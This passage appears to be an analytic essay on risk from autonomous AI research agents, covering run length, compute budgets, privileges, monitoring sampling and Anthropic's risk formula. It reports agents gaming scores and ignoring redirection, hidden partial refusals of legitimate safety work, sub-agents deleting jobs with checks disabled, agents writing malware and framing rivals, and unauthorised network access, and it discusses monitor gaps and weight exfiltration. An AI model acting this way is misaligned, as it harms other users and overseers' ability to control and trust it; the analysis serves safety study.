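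Ord and Hamilton also both model task failure. The hazard of harmful acts could rise while the hazard of failure falls, for instance if an agent becomes more determined to finish as it nears the end.

### Whether longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

If an agent fails, it matters whether it would fail the same way again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., early 2026) studied this by giving models the same tasks repeatedly and splitting their errors into bias, the mistakes that recur each time, and variance, the mistakes that differ between attempts. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "incoherence". Across the tasks and leading models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so.

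Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be partly good news for teams using research agents, because repeating an experiment with a fresh agent has a fair chance of exposing a random error, though it would reproduce a consistent one.

However, incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while consistent errors stay as common as before. The models may also have reasoned longest about the hardest questions. And a saboteur needs only a few consistent errors in the right places, which could be hidden among many random ones.

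### Three research runs at Arcadia Impact

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave each alignment research task to a group of four to six Claude agents. A group usually worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. Software scored every finding on a hidden test and posted the score to a leaderboard that all the agents could see.

The team found it hard to judge whether a run had gone well. Its most useful method was a "check-in", in which researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through, asked the copy what it was trying to achieve, and had another model score how closely the agent's aims matched their own. The original agent carried on without seeing the question. The team acknowledges that the copy could lie, but found it was often surprisingly frank.

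The first task was to teach a model made-up concepts, each a bundle of features such as a colour, an animal and a shape, without making the model less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins revealed some misbehaviour that the scores had not, though it didn't spoil the overall result. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had concluded that the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

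In the second run, agents had to train a backdoor into a model (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. The first methods already reached the top score on the leaderboard, so the agents devised harder tests of their own and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers this by far the most successful of the three runs. But the agents described their work in increasingly private jargon, until the researchers struggled to tell what the agents were doing. This drift happened in all of the team's runs, and it means reviewers learn less from a late check than from an early one.

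The third task was the most open-ended. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and a model scored the drafts. Almost at once, the agents worked out that the scores were noisy and began resubmitting the same text, hoping for a high score by chance. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told them to go back to gathering evidence, but the agents kept following their original instruction to raise the score.

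The team repeated this run with a different model, for 16 hours instead of 6 and without intervening, and got much the same result. They had also repeated the second task, with the same result. This is some evidence against relying on repeat runs to expose problems, since an incentive to chase a score affects every copy of an agent. The agents also started chasing the score so early that run length was probably not the main cause. A check in the first hour would have found most of the problems in the third run.

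Working for longer seemed to matter in one case. During the repeat of the third task, one agent restarted with an empty record, stopped resubmitting other agents' work and began collecting data from an online forum. It returned to chasing scores when it lost first place on the leaderboard. So an agent's behaviour can depend on what happened earlier in its run, contrary to the assumption of a constant hazard rate, and a fresh start may sometimes help for a while. But the team chose these three tasks as illustrations and didn't vary run length independently of other factors, so the tasks can't show how much risk each extra hour adds.

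### A refusal that went unnoticed for three days

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents looked for training data that would seem harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and sent their datasets to an automatic scoring system. Researchers mostly tracked the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries.

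One agent became uneasy about producing data designed to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to only refine existing techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone thought progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

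The agents did no direct damage, and opinions differ on how badly they behaved. Anthropic was troubled that they had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers their reluctance understandable because the task was to invent ways of making models misbehave. He blames the company's process more than the model and thinks agents should be free to openly refuse tasks they don't want to do. Both consider hidden partial refusals a problem.

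The errors in this case had a shared cause. One agent's decision spread to several others through the notebook, so adding more agents would not have provided independent attempts at the task. The detection rate also depends on what people look at. The scores could have kept looking normal for weeks, but a researcher who read the notebook every morning would probably have found the refusal within a day.

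Reading the notebook worked only because the first agent had written down its reasons. If it hadn't, the main clue would have been slow progress, which has many innocent causes in research.

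## Compute budgets and access to machines

If a company limits its agent to 8-hour runs but lets it run 42 copies of itself, the copies do 336 hours of work in a day. At a constant hazard rate, they carry the same risk as one agent working nonstop for two weeks. But a person could check on the single agent every day, whereas the copies would all finish before the first daily check.

A compute budget can be used to run more copies of an agent, run more experiments or train new models, and the risk grows differently with each. The budget doesn't determine the agent's access to files, machines and networks, and some of the most damaging things it could do with that access need almost no compute.

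### More copies

Copies that work separately add risk much as extra hours do, but copies that communicate may achieve things that none of them would alone. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while copies of the same model working independently found 21. With Claude Opus 4.8, the group found 41 and the independent copies found 14.

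These figures overstate the benefit of coordination, because the groups also used far more tokens. About half of the Mythos Preview group's findings were outside the folders that the independent agents were told to search. Without those findings, the group would still have about six times as many as the independent agents, though the extra tokens may explain some of that difference. A company that tests one agent alone may therefore learn little about what a group could do with a larger budget.

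Groups of agents are also harder to monitor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign in which attackers split harmful tasks among several agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch them. People, not the agents, planned that split, but a monitor that reads one research agent's record at a time would have the same weakness.

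Extra copies of an agent don't add independent judgment in proportion to their number. MindStudio's *AI agents real world misbehavior examples* describes an Anthropic test in which several agents collaborated on text-based fantasy games. The games had strikingly similar flaws, including the wrong speed and confusing interfaces, apparently because agents try a narrower range of actions than a diverse group of people would.

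### The best of many experiments

When an agent runs many experiments and reports the best result, that result is usually partly luck. Suppose the agent tries many sets of training examples to reduce deceptive answers, and none works. The small model's true deception rate stays at 18%, but the measured rate varies from one experiment to the next. With 1,000 test questions, chance alone gives these measurements a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of about 1.2 percentage points.

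If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one experiment scores below *x*, the chance that all *n* experiments score below *x* is *F*(*x*)^*n*. The best score therefore keeps rising with *n*, even if every experiment measures only noise. The table assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

| Experiments | Average distance of the best result from the mean, in standard deviations | Best measured deception rate | Odds of a result this good by chance in a single experiment |
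|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 16.2% | 1 in 16 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 15.8% | 1 in 32 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14.1% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 13.4% | 1 in 17,000 |

The narrow budget covers 20 of these experiments and the wide one covers 10,000. With 500 times the budget, the false improvement only about doubles, from 2.2 points to 4.6. But a reader who knows only about the winning experiment would think the larger improvement was about 500 times less likely to be luck than the smaller one.

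An agent with a larger budget also finds more real improvements. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 sets of examples really do lower the deception rate by 3 points. An agent that tries only 20 sets at random has about a 2% chance of including any of those ten. An agent that tries all 10,000 will include them, and its best result will come from one of the ten about 60% of the time. Otherwise, its best result will come from a set that has no real effect and scored well by chance.

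The company could distinguish these cases by repeating the winning training from a new random start and testing the result on 4,000 new questions, which halves the noise. A useless method would score around 18% and a real improvement around 15%, so a cut-off halfway between them would give the right answer about 99% of the time. The extra training would use 5 GPU-hours out of 50,000.

The new questions are a fair test only as long as the agent can't keep trying them. If it sees the result, picks another candidate and tests again, it is once more choosing the luckiest of many. Wen and colleagues' agents did this with random starts, and the agents at Arcadia Impact did it by resubmitting the same text. New questions also can't fix a flawed measure, such as a grader that counts evasive answers as honest.

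Where new data are scarce, a reviewer can require a larger improvement as the number of experiments grows. One common method divides the accepted chance of a false finding by the number of experiments. If the overall chance is kept at 5%, a result would have to beat the average by about 3.4 points after 20 experiments and 5.3 points after 10,000. The reviewer needs an accurate count of experiments, preferably from the cluster's records, because the agent's summary may leave out failed experiments.

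### Training new models

An agent with enough compute can train a model whose behaviour nobody has checked. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, takes the least compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 29 GPU-hours.

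| Training job | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 0.3 |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 29 |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens | 83 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens | 410,000 |

Even the narrow budget of 100 GPU-hours would therefore be enough to fine-tune a fairly capable model, while the wide budget of 50,000 is far too small to train one from scratch. For fine-tuning, the risk probably jumps when the agent first gets a capable model's weights (its stored parameters) and enough processors at once to fit them in memory. A cap on total GPU-hours is much more effective at stopping the agent from training a large model from scratch than at stopping it from fine-tuning one.

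A company can't tell from safety tests of the original model how the fine-tuned version will behave. For example, according to Zvi, Anthropic trained a model on a dataset meant to teach it to report its own bad behaviour, but a bug made the training reward the bad behaviour too. The model was then roughly twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point in training to continue a harmful reply that someone had already started for it. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted the training from before the mistake.

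People noticed that bug because they were testing the model during a major training run. A research agent might fine-tune hundreds of small variants, and nobody would test each one as carefully. Most of these variants would do no harm while unused. The danger rises sharply when someone gives one of them tools or uses its output to train another model, so a company could concentrate its safety tests on those two steps.

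Agents can also influence new models without a training budget of their own. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic makes heavy use of its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data. An agent that writes training data can spread an error into a far larger training run that someone else pays for. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, poisoning the training data of future models is one of the eight routes to catastrophic harm in Anthropic's threat model. Zvi relays Nate Soares's point that even a well-meaning AI could create a dangerous system by being sloppy when it trains a new model or starts other agents.

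### Quotas and privileges

A quota limits how much of a resource an agent can use, while a privilege permits a particular kind of action. Compute budgets are quotas, and they limit waste well. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, an agent that resubmits a broken job all night can waste at most $200 under the narrow budget and $100,000 under the wide one. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a loss of this kind, and a $5,000 cap would have prevented nine tenths of it.

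A compute cap has to work even if the agent ignores it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of instructions that tell Claude to flag anything over a hundred dollars. Such an instruction works only if the model complies, whereas the software that schedules jobs on a cluster can refuse new ones when the budget runs out. The cap also has to cover an agent and everything it starts. If each new agent gets its own 100 GPU-hours, an agent that starts 499 others has 50,000 GPU-hours in total.

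Privileges need other kinds of limits, because the harm they allow may take only seconds of computing.

| Access | Possible harm with little compute | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Deleting or changing someone else's data | Read-only access, or write access to one folder |
| A shared cluster | Cancelling other people's jobs | Each agent can cancel only the jobs it started |
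| Stored model weights | Copying a model out of the company | Approval by two people, and a cap on outgoing traffic |
| A network connection | Breaking into outside systems | A short list of permitted addresses |
| The right to start agents | Creating agents with fewer restrictions | New agents inherit their parent's limits |

A compute budget may do little to prevent an agent from copying model weights, because copying them requires hardly any GPU use. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, which could be sent out of the company in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A quota can restrict copying if it limits outgoing traffic instead. At one megabyte per second, the same transfer would take about 39 hours, giving someone much longer to notice. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic and also requires two people to approve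 access to weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary written from a security perspective.

A network connection can be dangerous even if nobody knows the agent has it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A smaller compute budget would not have closed that connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated check that looks for models unexpectedly getting online or trying to escape a test environment. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

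Credentials can also give an agent more access than anyone intended. In one example from Anthropic, an agent searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Those tokens might have been meant for a different task, so the company's automated check blocks such searches. Keeping unrelated credentials off any machine the agent uses would be safer still.

Narrow access makes an agent less useful, since an agent that can't write to shared systems can't repair them or launch jobs on them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it has made its developers more productive. The company argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but accepts that the potential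 damage keeps growing as capabilities and access expand.

### The jobs an agent deleted at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an incident in which several privileges combined. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring of past activity didn't cover it. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. The monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents either, and one of them deleted many jobs.

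People discovered the problem from the deletion itself. No monitoring system had flagged the agents beforehand. If a sub-agent had instead made a small change to a dataset, there might have been no obvious damage to alert anyone.

Anthropic believes that the agent mistakenly deleted other users' jobs while trying to delete only its own, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that deliberately deleted those jobs to free up processors could have left the same gap in the queue. The two explanations call for different responses, since a mistake would suggest that the agent identified jobs poorly, while deliberate deletion would suggest that it was willing to harm other users to finish its task.

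The innocent explanation is quite plausible. In another example from Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An automated check blocked the attempt, which could have deleted someone else's job.

In the larger incident, the open-ended task let the agent choose its own methods. It could also start other agents, and the unsafe setting spread to all of them. Without permission checks, these sub-agents could act on a mistake immediately, and their access to the cluster let the mistake affect many jobs. The compute budget seems to have mattered little, because deleting jobs takes almost no processing.

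Removing one of these privileges might have been enough to prevent the damage. If the sub-agents could have deleted only jobs they had started, a mistake about ownership would not have harmed anyone else's work. Turning the permission checks back on would have been less reliable if it meant asking a person, given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Better logs would probably have shown what the agent was trying to do, but they would not have saved the jobs.

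Anthropic has since introduced controls that it says would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running without permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters, though the company says it is working on this.

### Three agents in one project

The sub-agent may not have realised that the jobs it deleted belonged to anyone else. Agents can also damage each other's work on purpose. *When AI agents clash* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put three Claude agents in the same software project with incompatible instructions. None knew the others were there. When changes kept interfering with their work, they assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them.

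As the conflict escalated, agents disabled each other's accounts, revoked permissions and cut off access to shared computing resources. Some wrote self-replicating programs, and some wrote scripts to frame another agent for the damage. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* says that the self-replicating malware appeared within four hours, so a daily check would have come too late to prevent it.

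Extracts quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* describe runs that ended in different ways. One agent often won by locking the others out, while in other runs some agents gave up and refused to escalate further. Some worked out that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They apologised in notes left in the project, agreed a truce, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene.

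According to ThaiCERT, newer models such as Mythos resolved the conflict themselves in 98% of cases but still tended to start by trying to disable the other agents. A success rate based on how the conflict ended would miss any early damage. On a real cluster, an agent could destroy up to two weeks of work by killing a colleague's two-week training job, even if it then negotiated a truce.

The researchers set up the conflict deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often agents would fight over a real cluster. But research teams could easily create similar conditions by accident, for instance if one researcher asks an agent to keep a shared dataset unchanged and another asks an agent to clean it. A larger compute budget would not resolve that disagreement. A larger budget or a fixed share for each agent might reduce fights over processors, but agents with administrator rights could still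 lock each other out. Giving them ordinary accounts would remove most of that power. The agents would also need to know who else was using the system and have a quick way to reach a person, since in many of the successful runs they eventually asked for a person.

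## Whether permissions add to capability or multiply it

An agent with administrator rights can do more damage if it can also write self-replicating programs. A company needs to know how much more to decide which agents to restrict first. If capability and permissions each add a fixed amount of risk, removing administrator rights from a weak agent prevents as much harm as removing them from a strong one. If their effects multiply, restricting the strong agent prevents far more harm.

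Suppose a company counts the serious incidents its research agents cause per 1,000 runs. It finds that with narrow permissions, a weak model causes 1 and a strong model causes 3, while with wide permissions, the weak model causes 4. The company still lacks the important rate for the strong model with wide permissions.

| | Narrow grants | Wide grants |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 | 4 |
| Strong model | 3 | 6 if the effects add, 12 if they multiply |

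If the effects add, the stronger model contributes 2 incidents and the wider grants contribute 3, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If they multiply, the stronger model triples the rate and the wider grants quadruple it, which gives 1 × 3 × 4 = 12.

Statisticians measure an interaction as a difference between two differences. Widening the grants adds 3 incidents for the weak model. For the strong model, it adds 3 if the effects add (6 − 3) and 9 if they multiply (12 − 3), so the interaction is 0 in the first case and 6 in the second. A real result could also fall between these values or below both. If the strong model's rate with wide grants were 8, the interaction would be 2. If the rate were 5, the interaction would be −1, meaning that widening the grants adds fewer incidents for the strong model than for the weak one.

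The answer also depends on the scale, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 is a doubling, the rates 1, 3, 4 and 12 become 0, 1.58, 2 and 3.58, and the difference of differences is now zero. If the last rate is 6, its logarithm is 2.58 and the interaction is −1, because the strong model causes half as many incidents as it would if the effects multiplied. Anyone who reports an interaction between capability and permissions therefore has to say which scale they used.

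A company deciding where to focus its safety effort should normally use the ordinary scale, which measures the number of incidents prevented. If the effects multiply, narrowing permissions cuts incidents by 75% for both models, but that means 3 fewer incidents for the weak model and 9 fewer for the strong one.

### Anthropic's risk formula

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a formula for catastrophic harm from misaligned models. As Zvi relays it, the formula splits the risk into terms and each term into three factors:

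risk = sum of (probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × unmitigated share)

The unmitigated share is the part of expected harm that safeguards don't prevent. Each term covers a kind of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as working around a restriction to finish a task. Pervasive misalignment would appear across many kinds of input, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

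| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Unmitigated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm | See previous column | Low |

The first two terms are small for different reasons. Known misalignment does happen, so Anthropic relies on its harm being minor and the safeguards working. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the company relies mostly on the probability being very low.

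Two more terms cover routes to harm that Anthropic hasn't listed and misalignment that someone creates on purpose. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low". Zvi points out that the total therefore can't be "very low", because a sum can't be smaller than its largest term. Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" in August, but for another reason. According to ai.rud.is, it acted mainly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, and thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

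Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) used a simpler version with two factors. To cause harm, a model must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet rated its overall risk higher than that of earlier models. This is possible because the two factors multiply. If a new model attempts harm half as often but succeeds three times as often, the risk rises by 50%. Anthropic gave no such figures, but its explanation is consistent with this example, since it said the model was more capable, worked with more autonomy and was better at getting around restrictions.

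Anthropic (2025) found in a pilot risk report that Claude Opus 4's limitations gave strong reassurance about routes to harm that require long, highly reliable work and evasion of detection, but less reassurance about other routes. More capability therefore matters most on the routes that Opus 4 was too unreliable to complete.

### Grants that multiply and grants that add

Each of the four grants can change one or more factors in the formula. A longer run mainly raises the probability, because it gives an agent more chances to cause harm. If nobody signs off on experiments, safeguards stop fewer harmful ones, so the unmitigated share rises. A wider grant of compute and machines can raise two factors. Access to more machines increases the expected harm, and extra compute increases the probability if the agent uses it to run more copies of itself.

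Permission to judge results can also raise two factors, because the agent's mistakes may reach more decisions and people have fewer chances to catch them. Part of Anthropic's case against widespread sandbagging (deliberately holding back effort) is that its researchers stay involved and sceptical. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* argues that this protection weakens as automation increases, because people watch scores and summaries instead of the work. The unmitigated share can therefore rise even if the company removes no safeguard.

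At the hazard rate used earlier, the hypothetical agent has a 0.8% chance of deleting someone's data in an 8-hour run and a 28.5% chance in a two-week run. Suppose a deletion destroys 1 day of work on isolated machines and 40 days of work on the shared cluster, and that a reviewer stops half of all harmful deletions.

| Grants | Chance | Days lost | Unmitigated share | Expected loss in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
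| All narrow | 0.8% | 1 | 50% | 0.004 |
| Two-week run only | 28.5% | 1 | 50% | 0.14 |
| Cluster credentials only | 0.8% | 40 | 50% | 0.16 |
| No sign-off only | 0.8% | 1 | 100% | 0.008 |
| All three wide | 28.5% | 40 | 100% | 11.4 |

Measuring each of the three grants separately and adding the effects gives an expected loss of about 0.3 days. The actual loss is nearly 40 times higher because the grants act on different factors of the same route. No single wide grant looks alarming, so a company that approves them one at a time could easily miss the danger.

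The risks from permissions add rather than multiply when each permission affects a separate route to harm. Suppose the same agent has a 10% chance of producing a misleading result, which would waste 20 days of the team's work. If a researcher judges the results and catches half of these mistakes, the expected loss is 1 day. If the agent judges its own results and people catch only a tenth of the mistakes, the expected loss is 1.8 days. Cluster credentials don't affect this risk, but they add about 0.16 days of expected loss from deletions in either case.

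An agent's credentials and its authority over results would multiply its capability if one route to harm required both. For example, the agent could use its credentials to alter another team's test data and then use its authority to approve the conclusion.

Permissions can also add when they affect the same factor. If one credential opens a dataset worth 40 days of work and another opens a separate dataset worth 30, an agent that holds both can destroy 70 days of work, not 1,200. Whether two permissions add or multiply therefore depends on what each one changes, even though Anthropic's formula multiplies its factors.

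### More capable models may have fewer accidents

Greater capability can lower the risk from accidents while raising the risk from sabotage. Suppose a weak model causes an accident in 10% of its runs and a strong model in 2%, and that an accident sets work back 1 day with narrow permissions and 40 days with wide ones. Both models attempt sabotage in one run out of 1,000. Safeguards miss 5% of the weak model's attempts and 50% of the strong model's. A successful attempt does as much harm as losing 10 days of work with narrow permissions and 10,000 days with wide ones, because with wide permissions it could distort an important decision about safety.

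| Expected days lost per run | Weak, narrow | Weak, wide | Strong, narrow | Strong, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 0.1 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Sabotage | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Total | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.025 | 5.8 |

The strong model is safer than the weak one with narrow grants but more dangerous with wide grants. The interaction is about −3.1 for accidents and +4.5 for sabotage, for a total of +1.4.

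That result depends heavily on how often the models attempt sabotage. If they try in one run out of 10,000, the average loss with wide grants is about 1.3 days per run for the strong model and about 4 for the weak one. The interaction is then −2.7, so the company should worry more about giving wide access to the weak model. The interaction changes sign at about one attempt in 1,440 runs. A company would need about 4,300 runs with no attempts, and monitoring that would have caught any attempt, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that.

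For the same reason, a low average rate of misbehaviour is only somewhat reassuring. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final Mythos version attempted destructive behaviour in only 0.3% of cases in one set of tests. The analysis suggests that alignment can improve on average while the remaining failures become more severe, because people rely on the model more and give it more autonomy.

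The answer also depends on which harms Anthropic counts. Its February 2026 risk report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April update and the August report excluded honest mistakes. That exclusion leaves out the harms that a better model is most likely to reduce. It also leaves out a lot of real damage, as Zvi complains. He argues that the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in mostly caused incidental harm, which a narrow focus on deliberate harm would miss.

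### The limit at 100%

The rate of incidents can keep rising, but the probability that a run has at least one incident can't exceed 100%. Suppose that probability is 10% for a weak model with narrow permissions, 30% for a strong model with narrow permissions, and 40% for the weak model with wide permissions. Multiplying the effects would mean tripling and quadrupling the 10%, which gives 120% for the strong model with wide permissions, and that is impossible.

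One solution is to multiply the hazard rates and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 82%. Adding the probabilities gives 60%, so the two answers differ by about 22 percentage points, rather than the 60 points between 120% and 60%.

When the probabilities are closer to 100%, a test can't detect multiplication at all. If the first three are 50%, 90% and 95%, the fourth can be at most 100%, so the interaction on the ordinary scale is −35 percentage points or lower. This ceiling can make wide grants seem hardly to matter for strong models. Researchers can avoid this by counting the incidents in each run, or measuring the damage they cause, instead of only recording whether anything went wrong.

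### Agents that take access nobody gave them

So far, the strong model has stayed within the permissions it was given, but OpenAI's models didn't when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that AI models are getting better at finding exploits, so it is increasingly plausible that they will bypass measures such as sandboxes. Anthropic says in its April update that it can't rely on limited affordances alone to rule out any of the routes to harm it lists.

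Suppose that access and capability multiply, as in the first table, but that the strong model has a chance *q* of obtaining wide access when granted only narrow access. For simplicity, suppose also that the weak model never exceeds the access it is granted. The strong model's incident rate with narrow grants is then 3 × (1 − *q*) + 12 × *q*, or 3 + 9*q*.

| Chance of obtaining wide access anyway | Incidents with narrow grants | Incidents that narrow grants prevent | Interaction |
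|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 in 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 in 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Certain | 12 | 0 | −3 |

In the third row, actual access still multiplies the harm, but an experimenter who compared only the formal grants would find no interaction and conclude that the effects add. They would miss the interaction because most of the strong agents in the "narrow" group really have wide access. Experimenters should therefore record what each agent reached as well as what it had permission to reach.

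Such an agent makes formal grants less important and enforcement more important. Cutting *q* by ten percentage points prevents 0.9 incidents per 1,000 runs of the strong model with narrow grants. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) ask what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and limits that people enforce imperfectly.

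Narrow permissions may still be useful when they fail to contain an agent. An agent that copies a dataset with its own credentials looks much like any other user, but one that has to break out of a sandbox first may trigger an alarm, and the attempt is evidence of a serious problem. This only helps if somebody is watching and can respond before the agent does damage. The example also assumes that an agent that escapes behaves like one that was given wide access, but an agent willing to break out might be more willing to cause other harm.

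### Putting numbers on the formula

Zvi calls Anthropic's factored formula an "accounting identity", meaning that it is true by definition. He accepts that it would be fine if anyone could measure the factors. But a formula that holds for every possible agent can't show whether permissions matter more for capable ones. To find that out, a company has to estimate how each factor changes.

The unmitigated share may be the hardest factor to estimate. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors check 25% of potentially impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. The cybersecurity incidents that led to the higher risk rating all occurred in this other traffic.

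These rates matter for Anthropic's argument that its monitors would catch at least one of a model's repeated attempts at harm. If a model makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one falls in the monitored sample is 99.7% at a sampling rate of 25%. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 4%, and it takes 347 attempts to reach 50%. A monitor would also have to recognise the sampled attempt. Zvi adds that the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring, which filters out false alarms, also discarded most of the real problems in two of the company's test cases.

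Recent failures suggest that estimates of this factor can be badly wrong for a long time. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of the cybersecurity incidents went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, an 11-month safeguard failure that did not involve research agents. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, as ai.rud.is explains. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. But Anthropic published its February risk report during those 11 months, and later raised the rating it had given that risk.

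Even with an accurate catch rate, the formula may underestimate losses if safeguards miss serious incidents more often than minor ones. Suppose half of all incidents would each cause a 2-day delay if not stopped, and safeguards stop 90% of them. The other half would each cause a 98-day delay, and safeguards stop only 10% of them. Overall, safeguards stop half of the incidents, and the average delay without them would be 50 days. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of 25 days per incident, but the actual figure is about 44 days because most of the incidents that get through are serious. If agents hide their most serious sabotage most carefully, a simple count of blocked attempts would make the safeguards look much more effective than they are.

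A similar problem affects Anthropic's estimate that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Zvi disagrees, because pervasive misalignment could stay unknown only if detection had already failed.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's monitoring is good and misses 5% of the harm, and a 10% chance that it is bad and misses 90%. On average, it misses 13.5%. Suppose also that pervasive misalignment exists, and that it would go unnoticed 1% of the time with good monitoring and 80% with bad monitoring. If nobody has noticed it, the monitoring is probably bad, and the expected unmitigated share rises to about 81%. The formula still works, but only if it uses 81% instead of 13.5%.

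The same mistake can affect several factors. Many of Anthropic's arguments assume that its models can't reliably conceal misaligned plans, and Zvi notes that the company says many of its claims would fail if this were false. If a company's estimates of all three factors are 3 times too low, its estimate of the risk is 27 times too low. Writing out the formula shows critics which assumptions to attack, though it doesn't prevent such errors. Zvi, who thinks the risk may be "medium", could object to specific claims because Anthropic had stated them separately.

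Anthropic's descriptions of the danger also cover only two of the four cells in the two-by-two table. In February it considered serious harm very unlikely from unreliable models that work under close human review, and highly plausible from models that do major technical work with very little oversight. These are the weak model with narrow permissions and the strong model with wide ones. If the first caused 1 incident and the second caused 12, we couldn't tell how much of the increase came from capability, how much from permissions and how much from the combination.

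In practice, the other two cases may be uncommon. Anthropic expects companies would routinely let models as capable as its own research scientists work with little oversight. Redwood Research also thinks companies may grant agents more affordances as the agents work more autonomously. If permissions usually grow with capability, their effects are hard to separate using records of ordinary use.

### Frameworks that use the highest score

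Some frameworks sort agents into risk tiers instead of estimating harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, system reach, reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent is placed in the top risk tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension or if it operates at L5, the highest of Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels.

The framework also uses an average score, which is meant to help separate low risk from medium but can never change the result. An agent is in the lowest tier only if it scores 1 on every dimension, which makes its average 1. Any score of 2 puts it in at least the middle tier, whatever the average. This makes the rule stricter than it first appears. None of the framework's seven example agents is in the lowest tier, not even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types.

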